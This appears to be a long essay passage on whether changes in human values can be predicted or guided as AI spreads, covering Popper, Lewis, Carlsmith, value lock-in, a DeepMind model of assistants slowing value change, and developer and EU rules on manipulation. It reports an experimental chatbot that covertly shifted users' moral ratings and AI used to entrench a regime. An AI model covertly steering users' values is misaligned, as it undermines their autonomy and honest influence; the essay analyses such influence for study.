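These are idealised extremes, and real societies fall somewhere inside the triangle they form. Danaher thinks that for most of history societies had to balance only the individual against the collective. AI adds a third extreme, in which machines would do all the important thinking and people would at best enjoy the results. Danaher expects technologies and values to reinforce each other, so building better networks should lead a society to care more about cohesion, which should in turn lead it to improve its networks further.

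The values at the AI corner don't follow from the model in the way those at the other two do. Danaher defines each corner's values as those that protect and encourage that kind of intelligence. Freedom helps individuals think for themselves, and cohesion helps groups work together, but leisure and games are what people might turn to once machines did the thinking, and they do nothing to help the machines. Values that encouraged artificial intelligence would be more like a willingness to share personal data and defer to a machine's judgement. Harari's imagined future religion of "dataism", which Danaher mentions earlier in the paper, values data above all else and would fit this corner better than leisure and games do. The same technology could therefore lead to two quite different sets of values, and the model offers no way to choose between them.

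Danaher calls his model overly simple because it includes only one technological cause and leaves out many current moral disputes, such as those over identity politics. He also assumes that people would still matter most in a society that relied on AI, though he acknowledges that machines might come first.

### Which possibilities are realistic

There are too many possible changes in values to plan for them all. Hopster would consider only "realistic possibilities". These are possibilities that nothing people know rules out and that there is some positive reason to take seriously, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. A world that values only knee-scratching isn't ruled out, but there is no positive reason to take it seriously. A generation of mathematicians who don't care why a theorem is true would meet both conditions. Students could grow up relying on machine proofs,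 and people have already stopped caring how square roots are worked out because calculators do it for them.

Hopster also thinks Danaher relies too much on goods that philosophers already recognise. For example, people began to treat sustainability as a value in its own right only in the late twentieth century. Privacy used to be mainly about physical space and is now largely about information. Since new moral ideas often begin as responses to shared problems, Hopster suggests asking what problems societies will face next.

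He would also like to find signs that a value is about to change, but says researchers have hardly studied them. Moral disagreement seems an obvious sign to look for, but it isn't always followed by a large change in opinion. In the 1990s Americans argued fiercely about abortion and same-sex marriage. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023, while opinion on abortion changed much less.

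Many changes pass Hopster's test, since almost any change has some plausible mechanism. When the purpose is practical, he therefore recommends starting with changes that would do serious harm and then checking whether they are realistic. He takes this approach from climate research. The United Nations' climate panel judged in 2014 that the Atlantic current that warms Europe was highly unlikely to collapse this century. Hopster thinks the collapse is still a realistic possibility, and that policymakers should hear about it because it would cause so much damage. Engineers could likewise look for changes in values that would make a product harmful, and design the product so that they can adapt it.

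### Danaher's replies to his critics

Futurists are notorious for being wrong, and Danaher doesn't claim that people who study future values would predict them any better. He compares their work to scenario planning, in which people prepare for several futures without saying which will happen. This is a fair reply, but it makes the work hard to check. A long enough list of scenarios will include whatever happens, so nobody could tell a good list from a bad one by waiting to see the outcome. A useful list has to exclude some scenarios, or at least mark which ones deserve more attention.

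Another objection is that people cannot imagine a morality that isn't their own. Readers who accept dragons in a story often won't accept, even within the story, that killing a baby was right. Danaher replies that people can describe a morality without being drawn to it, just as a historian of science can work out what it was like to believe that the Sun went round the Earth. He adds that people can stretch the values they already have, for example by imagining that they cared for robots as much as for other humans. But people imagining future values have no equivalent of the letters, laws and sermons that historians use to correct their misunderstandings of the past.

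Forecasts can also alter what they predict. People who like the idea of a society without privacy may cite a forecast of one when they argue for looser laws, and people who hate it may organise to stop it. Danaher accepts this and points out that it is true of any forecast about human affairs. He hopes that considering many possible futures would make people's reactions less hasty. The influence of forecasts is welcome to anyone who wants to prevent a bad change, because a warning that people act on is useful even if the forecast turns out false.

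### Ideas nobody has had yet

Karl Popper raised a deeper difficulty in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which argues against the belief that history follows laws scientists could use to predict it. Danaher agrees with Popper that the study of future values can't be a strict science, but his summary of Popper's reasons leaves out the one that matters most for AI.

Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can know today what people will not discover until tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, that person would have to say what a wheel is, and would then have invented it.

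The same argument applies to values. New ideas change what people value, as the idea of sustainability did. Nobody can predict an idea in detail without already having it, so nobody can predict the changes in values that future ideas will cause. If machines learn to think better than people, they may produce new ideas faster than people ever have. A growing share of changes in values would then be unpredictable.

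This is a smaller problem for predicting inventions than for predicting moral ideas, because people can often foresee what an invention will do without knowing how it will work. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, published 28 years before the pill went on sale in the United States, contraception is reliable and casual sex is socially expected. Huxley could imagine this without knowing about the hormones in the pill, by supposing that somebody would find a dependable way to separate sex from pregnancy. Someone today could likewise think about what couples would do with a drug that removed jealousy, although no one knows how to make one. Moral ideas can't be foreseen in this way, because anyone who could say exactly what our descendants will find worth caring about, and why, would already have the idea and the argument for it.

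Even if machines produce new moral ideas, those ideas have to reach people and convince them before they change their values. The AI proofs that mathematicians can't follow suggest that machines may produce ideas faster than people can absorb them. Machines could still change values without anyone understanding their ideas, by inventing things that alter how people live. They might also become very good at explaining and persuading. But so far as anyone knows, no machine has produced a moral idea that changed what large numbers of people care about.

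Asking a superintelligent machine to forecast changes in values would help only in part. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. A machine that thought much better than people might foresee what they would come up with unaided, as a teacher can often tell what a bright pupil is about to notice. But it could not foresee its own future ideas or those of a better machine, and these would matter most if machines supplied most of the new ideas.

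### What remains predictable

Popper accepted some social predictions, namely claims that certain things will happen if certain conditions hold. Economists make such claims all the time. We can make the same kind of claim about the pressure on a value, the direction in which the value is likely to change and, more roughly, how fast it will change.

Pressure is the easiest to foresee. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in the 1960s that holding a value means being prepared to give something up for it, such as time, money or comfort, according to *Values and the Future*, Reason's review of a book he co-edited. People may therefore hold a value less firmly when they have to give up more for it or benefit less from it, even if nobody has argued against it. By this reasoning, someone in 1960 could have predicted that the pill would put pressure on chastity, and someone today can predict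 that machines able to do most jobs would put pressure on the belief that adults should earn their living.

Pressure on a value doesn't determine whether it will change, because some people will give up more to keep it, as the Amish do by refusing to own cars. Predicting which way values will change therefore requires evidence of how people have responded to pressure before. Inglehart's surveys provide some evidence about the effects of wealth, but no comparable record exists for the effects of machines that do people's thinking.

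How fast values will change is even harder to anticipate. If people form their values in childhood and keep them, as Inglehart believed, a society's values can change only as the old die and the young grow up, which takes decades. Some changes seem to follow this pattern. But support for same-sex marriage in America rose much too fast to be explained this way, so many adults must have changed their minds. Chatbots that talk to hundreds of millions of adults might make such rapid changes more common, or might slow them down by telling people what they already believe.

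### Keynes on the love of money

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes made a conditional forecast of this kind in his essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. If there were no major wars and populations didn't grow much, he expected living standards in the richer countries to be four to eight times as high after a hundred years. Perhaps fifteen hours of work a week would then be enough. He thought society had honoured greed because it helped capital to accumulate. Once accumulation stopped mattering, he expected people to regard the love of money as a possession as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He didn't object to wanting money as a means to enjoy life.

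The forecast passes Hopster's test because Keynes gave a plausible mechanism for the change. Income per person in Britain and the United States has also grown by an amount within the range he predicted, despite a world war and much larger populations.

Yet people don't seem to admire wealth any less. In annual surveys of new American college students, the share who called being very well off financially "essential" or "very important" rose from under half in the late 1960s to over 80% in the 2010s. Stylus' *America's Shifting Values* reports on a 2023 poll of Americans for The Wall Street Journal in which money, of the values it asked about, was the only one that had become more important over 25 years, while patriotism and religion had become less so. The pollsters switched from telephone interviews to mostly online questionnaires in that time, which may exaggerate the change, since people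 more readily admit to caring about money when they aren't talking to an interviewer.

Neither survey separates loving money from needing it, the distinction Keynes cared about. In the poll, 80% of respondents thought the American economy was in poor health, so many may have wanted money for security. Keynes's hundred years also don't end until 2030. But there is little sign of the change he expected. A likely reason is that his forecast left out the things people want only to feel superior to others, even though he recognized in the same essay that this desire may be insatiable.

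### American values in the year 2000

A more systematic attempt began at the University of Pittsburgh in 1965, with money from IBM and the Carnegie Corporation. Philosophers, economists and sociologists tried to work out how technology would affect American values by 2000. The project led to *Values and the Future* (1969), edited by Rescher and another philosopher, Kurt Baier.

They tried several methods, including a game about 20 technologies that they thought likely to arrive by then. Two teams of planners divided resources among the technologies, one aiming to maximise national income and the other to increase human freedom. Other players then judged the results as if they were living in 2000. Those who played teenagers, the poor and the old preferred the freer world more often than those who played housewives, middle-class workers or the cultural elite. But the two teams had made surprisingly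 similar choices. Reason's reviewer blames this on the players, who came from places such as IBM, the RAND Corporation and Harvard and had much the same values whatever the game told them to pursue.

The researchers also used a questionnaire to forecast which values would rise or fall. Reason prints the answers as a single list, but the reviewer's comments make the predicted direction of most of them fairly clear. Concern for all mankind, reasonableness, civic virtues, social welfare, public service and the love of beauty were expected to rise, while patriotism, domestic virtues, self-reliance, property rights, faith in progress and optimism were expected to fall.

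Much of this looks wrong. Pew Research Center's *Pew Values Update* (1998) found that Americans were still strongly individualistic and believed that hard work would be rewarded. Overwhelming majorities told the Pew Research Center (1999) that free enterprise was one reason for the nation's success, and people celebrated the century's inventions. In another survey by the Pew Research Center (1999), nearly two-thirds expected a serious terrorist attack on the United States within 50 years and more than a third expected a nuclear war, but these fears had little effect on their general optimism about the future. Civic virtues are harder to measure, but turnout in presidential elections fell from over 60% in the 1960s to about half in 2000.

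Some of the forecasts did better. Gallup found that approval of marriage between black and white Americans rose from 20% in 1968 to 64% in 1997, which is some evidence of a wider concern for other people. The share of births outside marriage rose from 8% in 1965 to 33% in 2000, as one would expect if domestic virtues were declining, though behaviour can change even when values don't. Patriotism declined later than forecast. In The Wall Street Journal's polling, 70% of Americans still called it very important in 1998, and 38% did in 2023.

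Of the eight values that allow a rough check, two moved as forecast, one did so after the deadline and five apparently did not, which is about as good as guessing. This score is uncertain because Pew's surveys describe the late 1990s, and self-reliance, for example, might have been even higher before then. The forecasters had no baseline, since the national surveys in which people ranked 18 goals in life began only in 1968 (Rokeach and Ball-Rokeach, 1989, *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981*).

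The forecast depended partly on technologies that failed to arrive. Its list of 20 included controlled fusion, weather control, household robots and a life span of 100 years. The researchers also seem to have assumed that the public spirit of the mid-1960s would keep growing, and few of their colleagues were likely to disagree. Rescher (1967), in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000*, noticed a similar slant in a national commission's list of values, which emphasised social values and omitted traditional virtues of character. In another paper, he warned that the view of the future became "increasingly clouded" a generation ahead.

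Alvin Toffler, later famous for *Future Shock*, was more confident. His introduction to *Values and the Future* predicted a new profession of "value-impact forecasters" that no corporation or government agency could do without. No such profession exists, although a few researchers still do similar work. *Predicting what future people value*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the idea that our descendants' values must be either like ours or unpredictable, and claims that researchers have already made significant progress. When a reader asked what they had achieved, the writer cited work by Hanson and Bostrom on how competition might eliminate compassion, but conceded that it offered important considerations rather than successful predictions.

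### What experts expect by 2035

In 2025 Elon University asked technology experts how AI would affect 12 human traits and capacities by 2035, and more than 300 answered. According to the university's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human*, most expected deep or even dramatic change. They expected the change to be mostly for the worse in nine of the traits, including empathy and moral judgement, people's sense of agency, and trust in shared values. Americans polled that September were more pessimistic and expected more harm than good for all 12, according to the university's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*.

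The experts' written answers, collected in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*, differ widely. Ray Schroeder, a retired professor who worked on online learning, thinks AI will make people less selfish by reminding them how their actions affect others. Jonathan Grudin expects people who can work mechanically on assigned tasks to prosper, and thinks humans may eventually interact like ants in a colony.

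This is a record of opinion in 2025 and gives little evidence about 2035. The experts chose whether to answer, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. They also had no more experience of a society transformed by AI than anyone else. Most of the 12 traits are abilities or states of mind rather than values, and even the item on shared values is about whether people trust them. People could lose that trust without changing their own values if they came to believe that their neighbours no longer lived by them.

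The forecast will also be hard to score, like the Pittsburgh researchers' work, unless someone measures these traits now. A team could give several thousand people Schwartz's questionnaire this year and again in 2035, and ask experts to predict which values' scores will change and by how much.

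## Whether changes in values can be guided

Someone who could predict exactly how an upbringing or a drug would change people's values could use that knowledge to give them whatever values he liked. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that this power would let a few people control everyone who came after them, and that those few would have only their own impulses to guide them.

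### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis thought that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the tool. People with aeroplanes can bomb those without them, and whoever runs the radio can use it for propaganda. Earlier generations also have power over later ones, since they decide who will be born and how to educate them. So far this power has been weak, because children resist. But if one generation learned to give its descendants any values it chose, every later generation would have to live with that choice. Lewis called the people who would make the choice the Conditioners, and expected a few hundred of them to rule over billions.

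Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children, but Lewis thought they were bound by the same standards they taught. He called these standards the Tao, Chinese for "the way", and believed that moral traditions everywhere recognise roughly the same ones. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country, and believes it, is passing on what he takes to be true. If he says it only because brave sons are useful, he is raising the boy for his own purposes, as a poultry-keeper raises chickens.

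Lewis argued that because the Conditioners would know how to produce any kind of conscience, they would have to decide which kind to produce. They couldn't appeal to duty, because they would also be deciding whether people should go on feeling any. They couldn't appeal to the survival of the species, because they could remove the wish for it to survive. Once they had set aside every standard that claims to be more than a feeling, they would follow whichever feeling was strongest. Some of their feelings might be kind, but only by luck. He thought that even well-meaning people in this position would have no grounds for preferring their kind impulses to their cruel ones.

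### Carlsmith's reply

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, responds to Lewis in a series of essays about how agents with different values should treat one another. He accepts part of Lewis's argument, finding it worryingly plausible that AI will let some people alive today have a lasting influence on the values that guide the future. Even if the whole world voted on those values, the voters would be a tiny minority of the people affected. But he denies that such influence has to be tyranny if there is no Tao.

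One problem is that Lewis's argument applies to ordinary parents too. If there are no objective moral standards, the Roman father has only his own preferences to go on. A mother deciding whether to teach her small daughter to share can't just respect the girl's own view, because the girl probably doesn't have one yet. Friends and artists also change what people care about. So without such standards, either most of human life is tyranny or some ways of shaping values are acceptable.

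Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses changing someone's values with deciding who will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. A passer-by diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to be alive. The passer-by has determined what Bob values, but hasn't changed the values of someone who already existed, as a burglar would by rewiring Alice's brain in her sleep. Bob is also as free as anyone else. If he gets a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, he will choose joy, as the passer-by foresaw. But he will choose it for his own reasons, and nothing prevents him from choosing paperclips.

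Carlsmith admits that this distinction doesn't settle the matter. A dictator could populate the future with happy copies of himself who are all loyal to his regime and might all be glad to exist. The distinction also helps little with today's chatbots, because they talk to people who already have values.

Carlsmith gives a more useful answer to Lewis's claim that people who could choose their values would have only impulses left to guide them. Suppose people could make themselves love cruelty instead of joy. Carlsmith thinks they could refuse because they love joy and don't want a cruel world. Lewis would object that they can't use their love of joy to decide whether to keep it. But people can judge the values they might have later by the values they have now, without first stepping outside all their values. Gandhi does this in the thought experiment where he refuses a pill that would make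 him want to kill.

A slave-owner could use his present values in the same way, and Lewis wanted an objective standard partly to rule that out. But people who believe in such a standard can still be wrong about what it requires. The Roman father may have been wrong that it is good to die for one's country, and his sincerity would have made him harder to persuade.

Carlsmith has no complete theory of acceptable influence on people who already exist. He thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can leave. He also thinks the method matters. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons, although both would change his brain. He doesn't think instilling true values would excuse adjusting his neurons, just as a Christian needn't approve of the Inquisition.

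Carlsmith makes an exception for defending others. He thinks it would be right to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The dart would be justified because it would prevent murder. It would be wrong to fire it at a peaceful neighbour just for loving paperclips.

Carlsmith's reply shows that people with power over future values needn't act only on impulse. But Lewis's worry about power doesn't depend on whether morality is objective. A few people might still decide for everyone else, and they would have to choose whether and how to use that power.

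### Fixing present values

People could try to make their own values permanent. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI as capable as humans would make it technically possible to preserve values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Regimes have usually changed because their rulers died, their officials disagreed about what the founders meant, or someone overthrew them. AI could help a regime guard against each of these. Computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping many copies and repairing any that differ from the rest. A written constitution would still need interpreting, but a regime could store AI systems that understood its values in detail and consult them when new questions arose. It could replace officials and soldiers with AI that didn't age or change sides, and reset any system that began to differ from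 its stored original. If the regime had no powerful rivals, it would be very hard to remove. This assumes it could make AI reliably pursue the goals it was given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

The best argument for making values permanent is that people could otherwise lose moral gains that took centuries to achieve. Someone who is sure that slavery is wrong may see no benefit in letting later generations reconsider, especially if persuasive machines could talk them into accepting slavery. But the same technology would preserve mistakes just as well. Many of the farmers in Morris's history sincerely accepted slavery, and with such machines they might have made it permanent. A regime could make only a few prohibitions permanent and leave everything else open to change, but it would have to be right about those few.

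AI assistants could also hold values in place by accident, according to a mathematical model by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Each person in the model has an assistant with a picture of that person's values, which it learned from past behaviour. Circumstances keep changing, and at any time some values suit them better than others. At each step, a person moves a fraction w of the way toward the values that suit the circumstances, and a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's picture. The assistant then moves its picture a fraction λ of the way toward the person's current values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, each person ends up behind them by

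lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v / w. In the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. If α were 0.5, the lag would be six times as long.

People in the model have little reason to suspect their assistants. The gap between a person's values and the assistant's estimate of those values is v / λ, no matter how strongly the assistant influences the person. At the default speed of 0.002, the gap is 0.02. By the paper's formula for trust, people would then use the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", because a person and an assistant can agree closely while both fall behind.

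The effect could also slow changes in a whole society's norms. In one version of the model, the norms people have to adapt to are pulled toward what people already value. If this pull is as strong as people's tendency to adapt, norms change at half the speed they otherwise would. Assistants with the default settings reduce the speed from half to a third.

The paper's term, "lock-in", is a little too strong for the basic version of the model, in which the assistant delays the change but doesn't prevent it. If circumstances stop changing, the assistant's picture of the user catches up, the pull disappears, and the user eventually adapts. Nobody has measured α in real users, so the size of the delay is unknown.

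Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a user's values fit the circumstances badly, an assistant should influence those values less and update its picture of the user faster. It needs to do both, because if it only reduced its influence, it would keep its old picture and later pull the user back towards their old values. But an assistant could do this only if it could tell which values suited the circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues also assume that those values are the right ones to adopt, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation.

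Suppose a government begins to persecute a minority, and citizens who go along with it do better than those who don't. An adaptive assistant would detect that its user's old values no longer fit the new conditions and abandon them. An assistant that kept those values might help the user resist. So the designer of an adaptive assistant has to decide which changes in values are good.

### Extrapolating what people would want

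Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was meant to avoid making present mistakes permanent. In his simplest example, someone wants a diamond and chooses box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would hand over box B, because the person really wants the diamond. Yudkowsky imagined a very powerful AI doing the same for all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share.

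He wanted the AI to be cautious. It should need more agreement to act than to refrain from acting, and it should hesitate if it couldn't predict what people would want, if their improved wishes conflicted, or if the result was so far from their present wishes that they wouldn't understand it.

This idea is attractive because programmers wouldn't need to have the right values themselves. If a farmer accepted slavery only because he had false beliefs about slaves, the AI would act on what he would want without those beliefs. But the programmers would still decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how. These programmers remind Carlsmith of Lewis's Conditioners, and he points out that the method merely transfers influence from a few people to everyone in the present generation. People born later would have a say only to the extent that people today would want them to.

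The main worry is that people might still disagree even after they were improved. If Hume was right that knowledge doesn't determine what people want for its own sake, two people could know everything and still want incompatible things. The order in which people learn things could matter too. An AI that extrapolated the values Helen had as an atheist, before her son died, would have to decide whether her kind neighbours came from a church or a mosque.

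There may not even be a fact for the AI to discover. Carlsmith imagines turning a baby into a superintelligence without letting it grow up first. The result might be a grotesque elaboration of playtime and wanting its mother, and nobody would say the baby had valued this all along. He thinks adults' values are more definite than a baby's but still partly unformed. Where they are unformed, an AI extrapolating them would create an answer and attribute it to the person.

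The AI Yudkowsky proposed would not act where people's wishes conflicted. That makes the method safer, but the AI might do very little. Most people would presumably want it to prevent human extinction, but they might never agree on how much of life to leave to machines, or on whether parents should be able to choose their children's values.

### Keeping options open

Toby Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction, then spend perhaps centuries discussing what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He and the philosopher William MacAskill call this period of discussion the long reflection. Unlike in Yudkowsky's plan, real people would do the thinking, so they could notice mistakes as they went and nobody would have to predict their conclusions.

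If humanity could survive for millions of years, we would lose little by waiting a few centuries, whereas a permanent mistake could spoil all that time. Carlsmith also thinks people should become much wiser before making irreversible choices, and shouldn't rush even with very clever AI to help them. He thinks the process would have to be fair and politically legitimate as well as wise, and respect people's boundaries.

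But not everyone would wait. If one country started giving its children a permanent loyalty to the state, the others would have to stop it or accept the result. Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would need something like a world government, which might never give up its power. MacAskill described a similar paradox in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To prevent anyone from locking in their values, people may have to lock in certain institutions, such as those that protect free debate.

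People's values would also keep changing during a long reflection, as they talked to AI every day, had children and competed for status. After two hundred years, they might agree because they had found good arguments, or because they had all grown up with the same assistants. Letting separate communities reflect in different ways and comparing their conclusions would help, since agreement between people with different influences would be better evidence that they had found good arguments.

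MacAskill's more recent work makes the task look harder. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) explains that the essays treat the best possible future as probably a very narrow target. If so, a society could keep every option open and still choose a mediocre future. MacAskill has also introduced the term "viatopia" for a society that hasn't decided on its final goal but is in a good position to guide itself toward one. Viatopia is easier to aim for than a finished utopia, but people who want different futures may also disagree about whether a society is in a good position.

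He has also argued that it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. A coalition would at least spread the power that Lewis feared. Some of his other work concerns choices that developers are already making. The page *William MacAskill* at Forethought, the research organisation where he works, lists two papers from March 2026 that he wrote with Tom Davidson. One is about the importance of AI character, and the other argues that AI should sometimes be "proactively prosocial". An assistant that encouraged its users, unprompted, to be generous would be influencing their values, even if most people approved.

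### Leaving change to individuals and competition

Anyone who distrusts all these plans might prefer that nobody guide values at all. People would choose their own friends, schools and chatbots, communities would compete for members, and values would change as they always have. No group like Lewis's Conditioners would choose values for everyone else. If one community adopted bad values, others could see the results and avoid adopting the same values.

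Carlsmith takes this view seriously. He notes that people can dominate one another in a way that natural forces can't. He also warns that plans to control the future can go too far. In another essay in the series, he discusses how deep mistrust of both nature and intelligence can lead people to seek extreme control.

But if one group decided not to shape people's values, governments, advertisers and religious movements would still try to. Changes that nobody directs aren't aimed at anyone's good either. Carlsmith points out that nature produced smallpox and dementia as well as human beings. He also sees no reason to treat undirected change as specially legitimate, because people are part of nature and their choices are as natural as chance or selection.

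Competition favours values that help their holders win. Individual freedom does not necessarily preserve variety either. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, suppose that values of +1 suit one person's circumstances and values of −1 suit another's. If they ignore each other, each settles on the values that suit them. If each is pulled toward the other as strongly as toward those values, they settle at +⅓ and −⅓. As social influence grows, both approach zero, which suits neither. This can happen without anyone planning it or using AI.

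Leaving values to individuals works best when people can choose between influences that really differ. A person who dislikes the values of one village can move to another. But if most people talk to chatbots made by a handful of companies, this policy leaves much of the influence on their values to those companies.

### What developers and the European Union prohibit

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their chatbots may influence people. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions if the appeal is accurate and relevant, but it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. Under the constitution's test, Claude has probably started to manipulate people if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it was influencing them.

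The constitution also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore asks Claude to be wary of promoting those views and to help people think for themselves. Claude also shouldn't encourage people to depend on it unless they would, on reflection, approve. Someone who asks for working code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also want help finding other support.

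The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibit the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts, or stressing some viewpoints while leaving out others. The assistant should normally take an objective point of view and shouldn't flatter people. In late 2025 OpenAI added guidance that the assistant shouldn't encourage users to isolate themselves or depend on it emotionally.

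Both documents leave much to the model's judgement. Anthropic's constitution defends this by arguing that rules "fail to anticipate every situation". Tomašev and colleagues quote this passage and think a model with good judgement should cope better with changing circumstances. But outsiders can check more easily whether a model has broken a rule than whether it has used good judgement.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also prohibits AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation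 to distort their behaviour in a similarly harmful way. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Influence that nobody intended

These rules would forbid some of the influence researchers have produced in experiments. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues built tried to change people's moral ratings without telling them, so it would fail Anthropic's test and probably break OpenAI's rule. It probably wouldn't break Article 5, because judging a favouritism case half a point less harshly is hardly significant harm.

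The friendly chatbots in the study by Kirk and colleagues are a harder case because attachment grew over weeks. Both companies discourage emotional dependence, but a single warm reply to a lonely person can look appropriate. A company would have to follow its users for weeks to find out whether its chatbot was causing attachment.

Rahman and colleagues found that neutral chatbots briefly shifted participants' priorities, even though, as far as anyone knows, the chatbots hid nothing and had no agenda. The rules hardly address this kind of influence. Anthropic's concern about nudging millions of people applies here, but Claude can't act on it by examining its own replies, because the shift showed up only in average scores. Detecting such an effect requires data on many users, so the company has to be responsible for looking for it.

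Article 5 covers techniques whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company need not intend the harm. But the system must use a prohibited technique, and a balanced discussion of someone's job offer isn't one. More fundamentally, the law protects people's ability to make informed decisions, which a change of values can leave intact. Someone who has come to care more about success and less about living near friends can be fully informed about a job in another city and accept it for reasons he now finds convincing.

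The values that developers choose for AI assistants can also make people's values more alike without any manipulation. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues give every assistant a set of values chosen by its developer, which makes different groups more alike even if they have little influence on one another. The researchers suggest that a constitution could instead be a family of principles suited to different contexts. This would preserve more variety, but the developer would still have to decide which differences to allow, since a community that despised its neighbours might ask for an assistant with the same attitude.

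Carlsmith observes that shaping someone's values by accident seems much less tyrannical than doing it on purpose. But a company that knows its model has this effect and does nothing about it can no longer call the influence an accident. A company could look for such effects before releasing a new model, using the kind of randomised trial that researchers have already run. If the model shifted people's priorities, the company could retrain it or warn its users.
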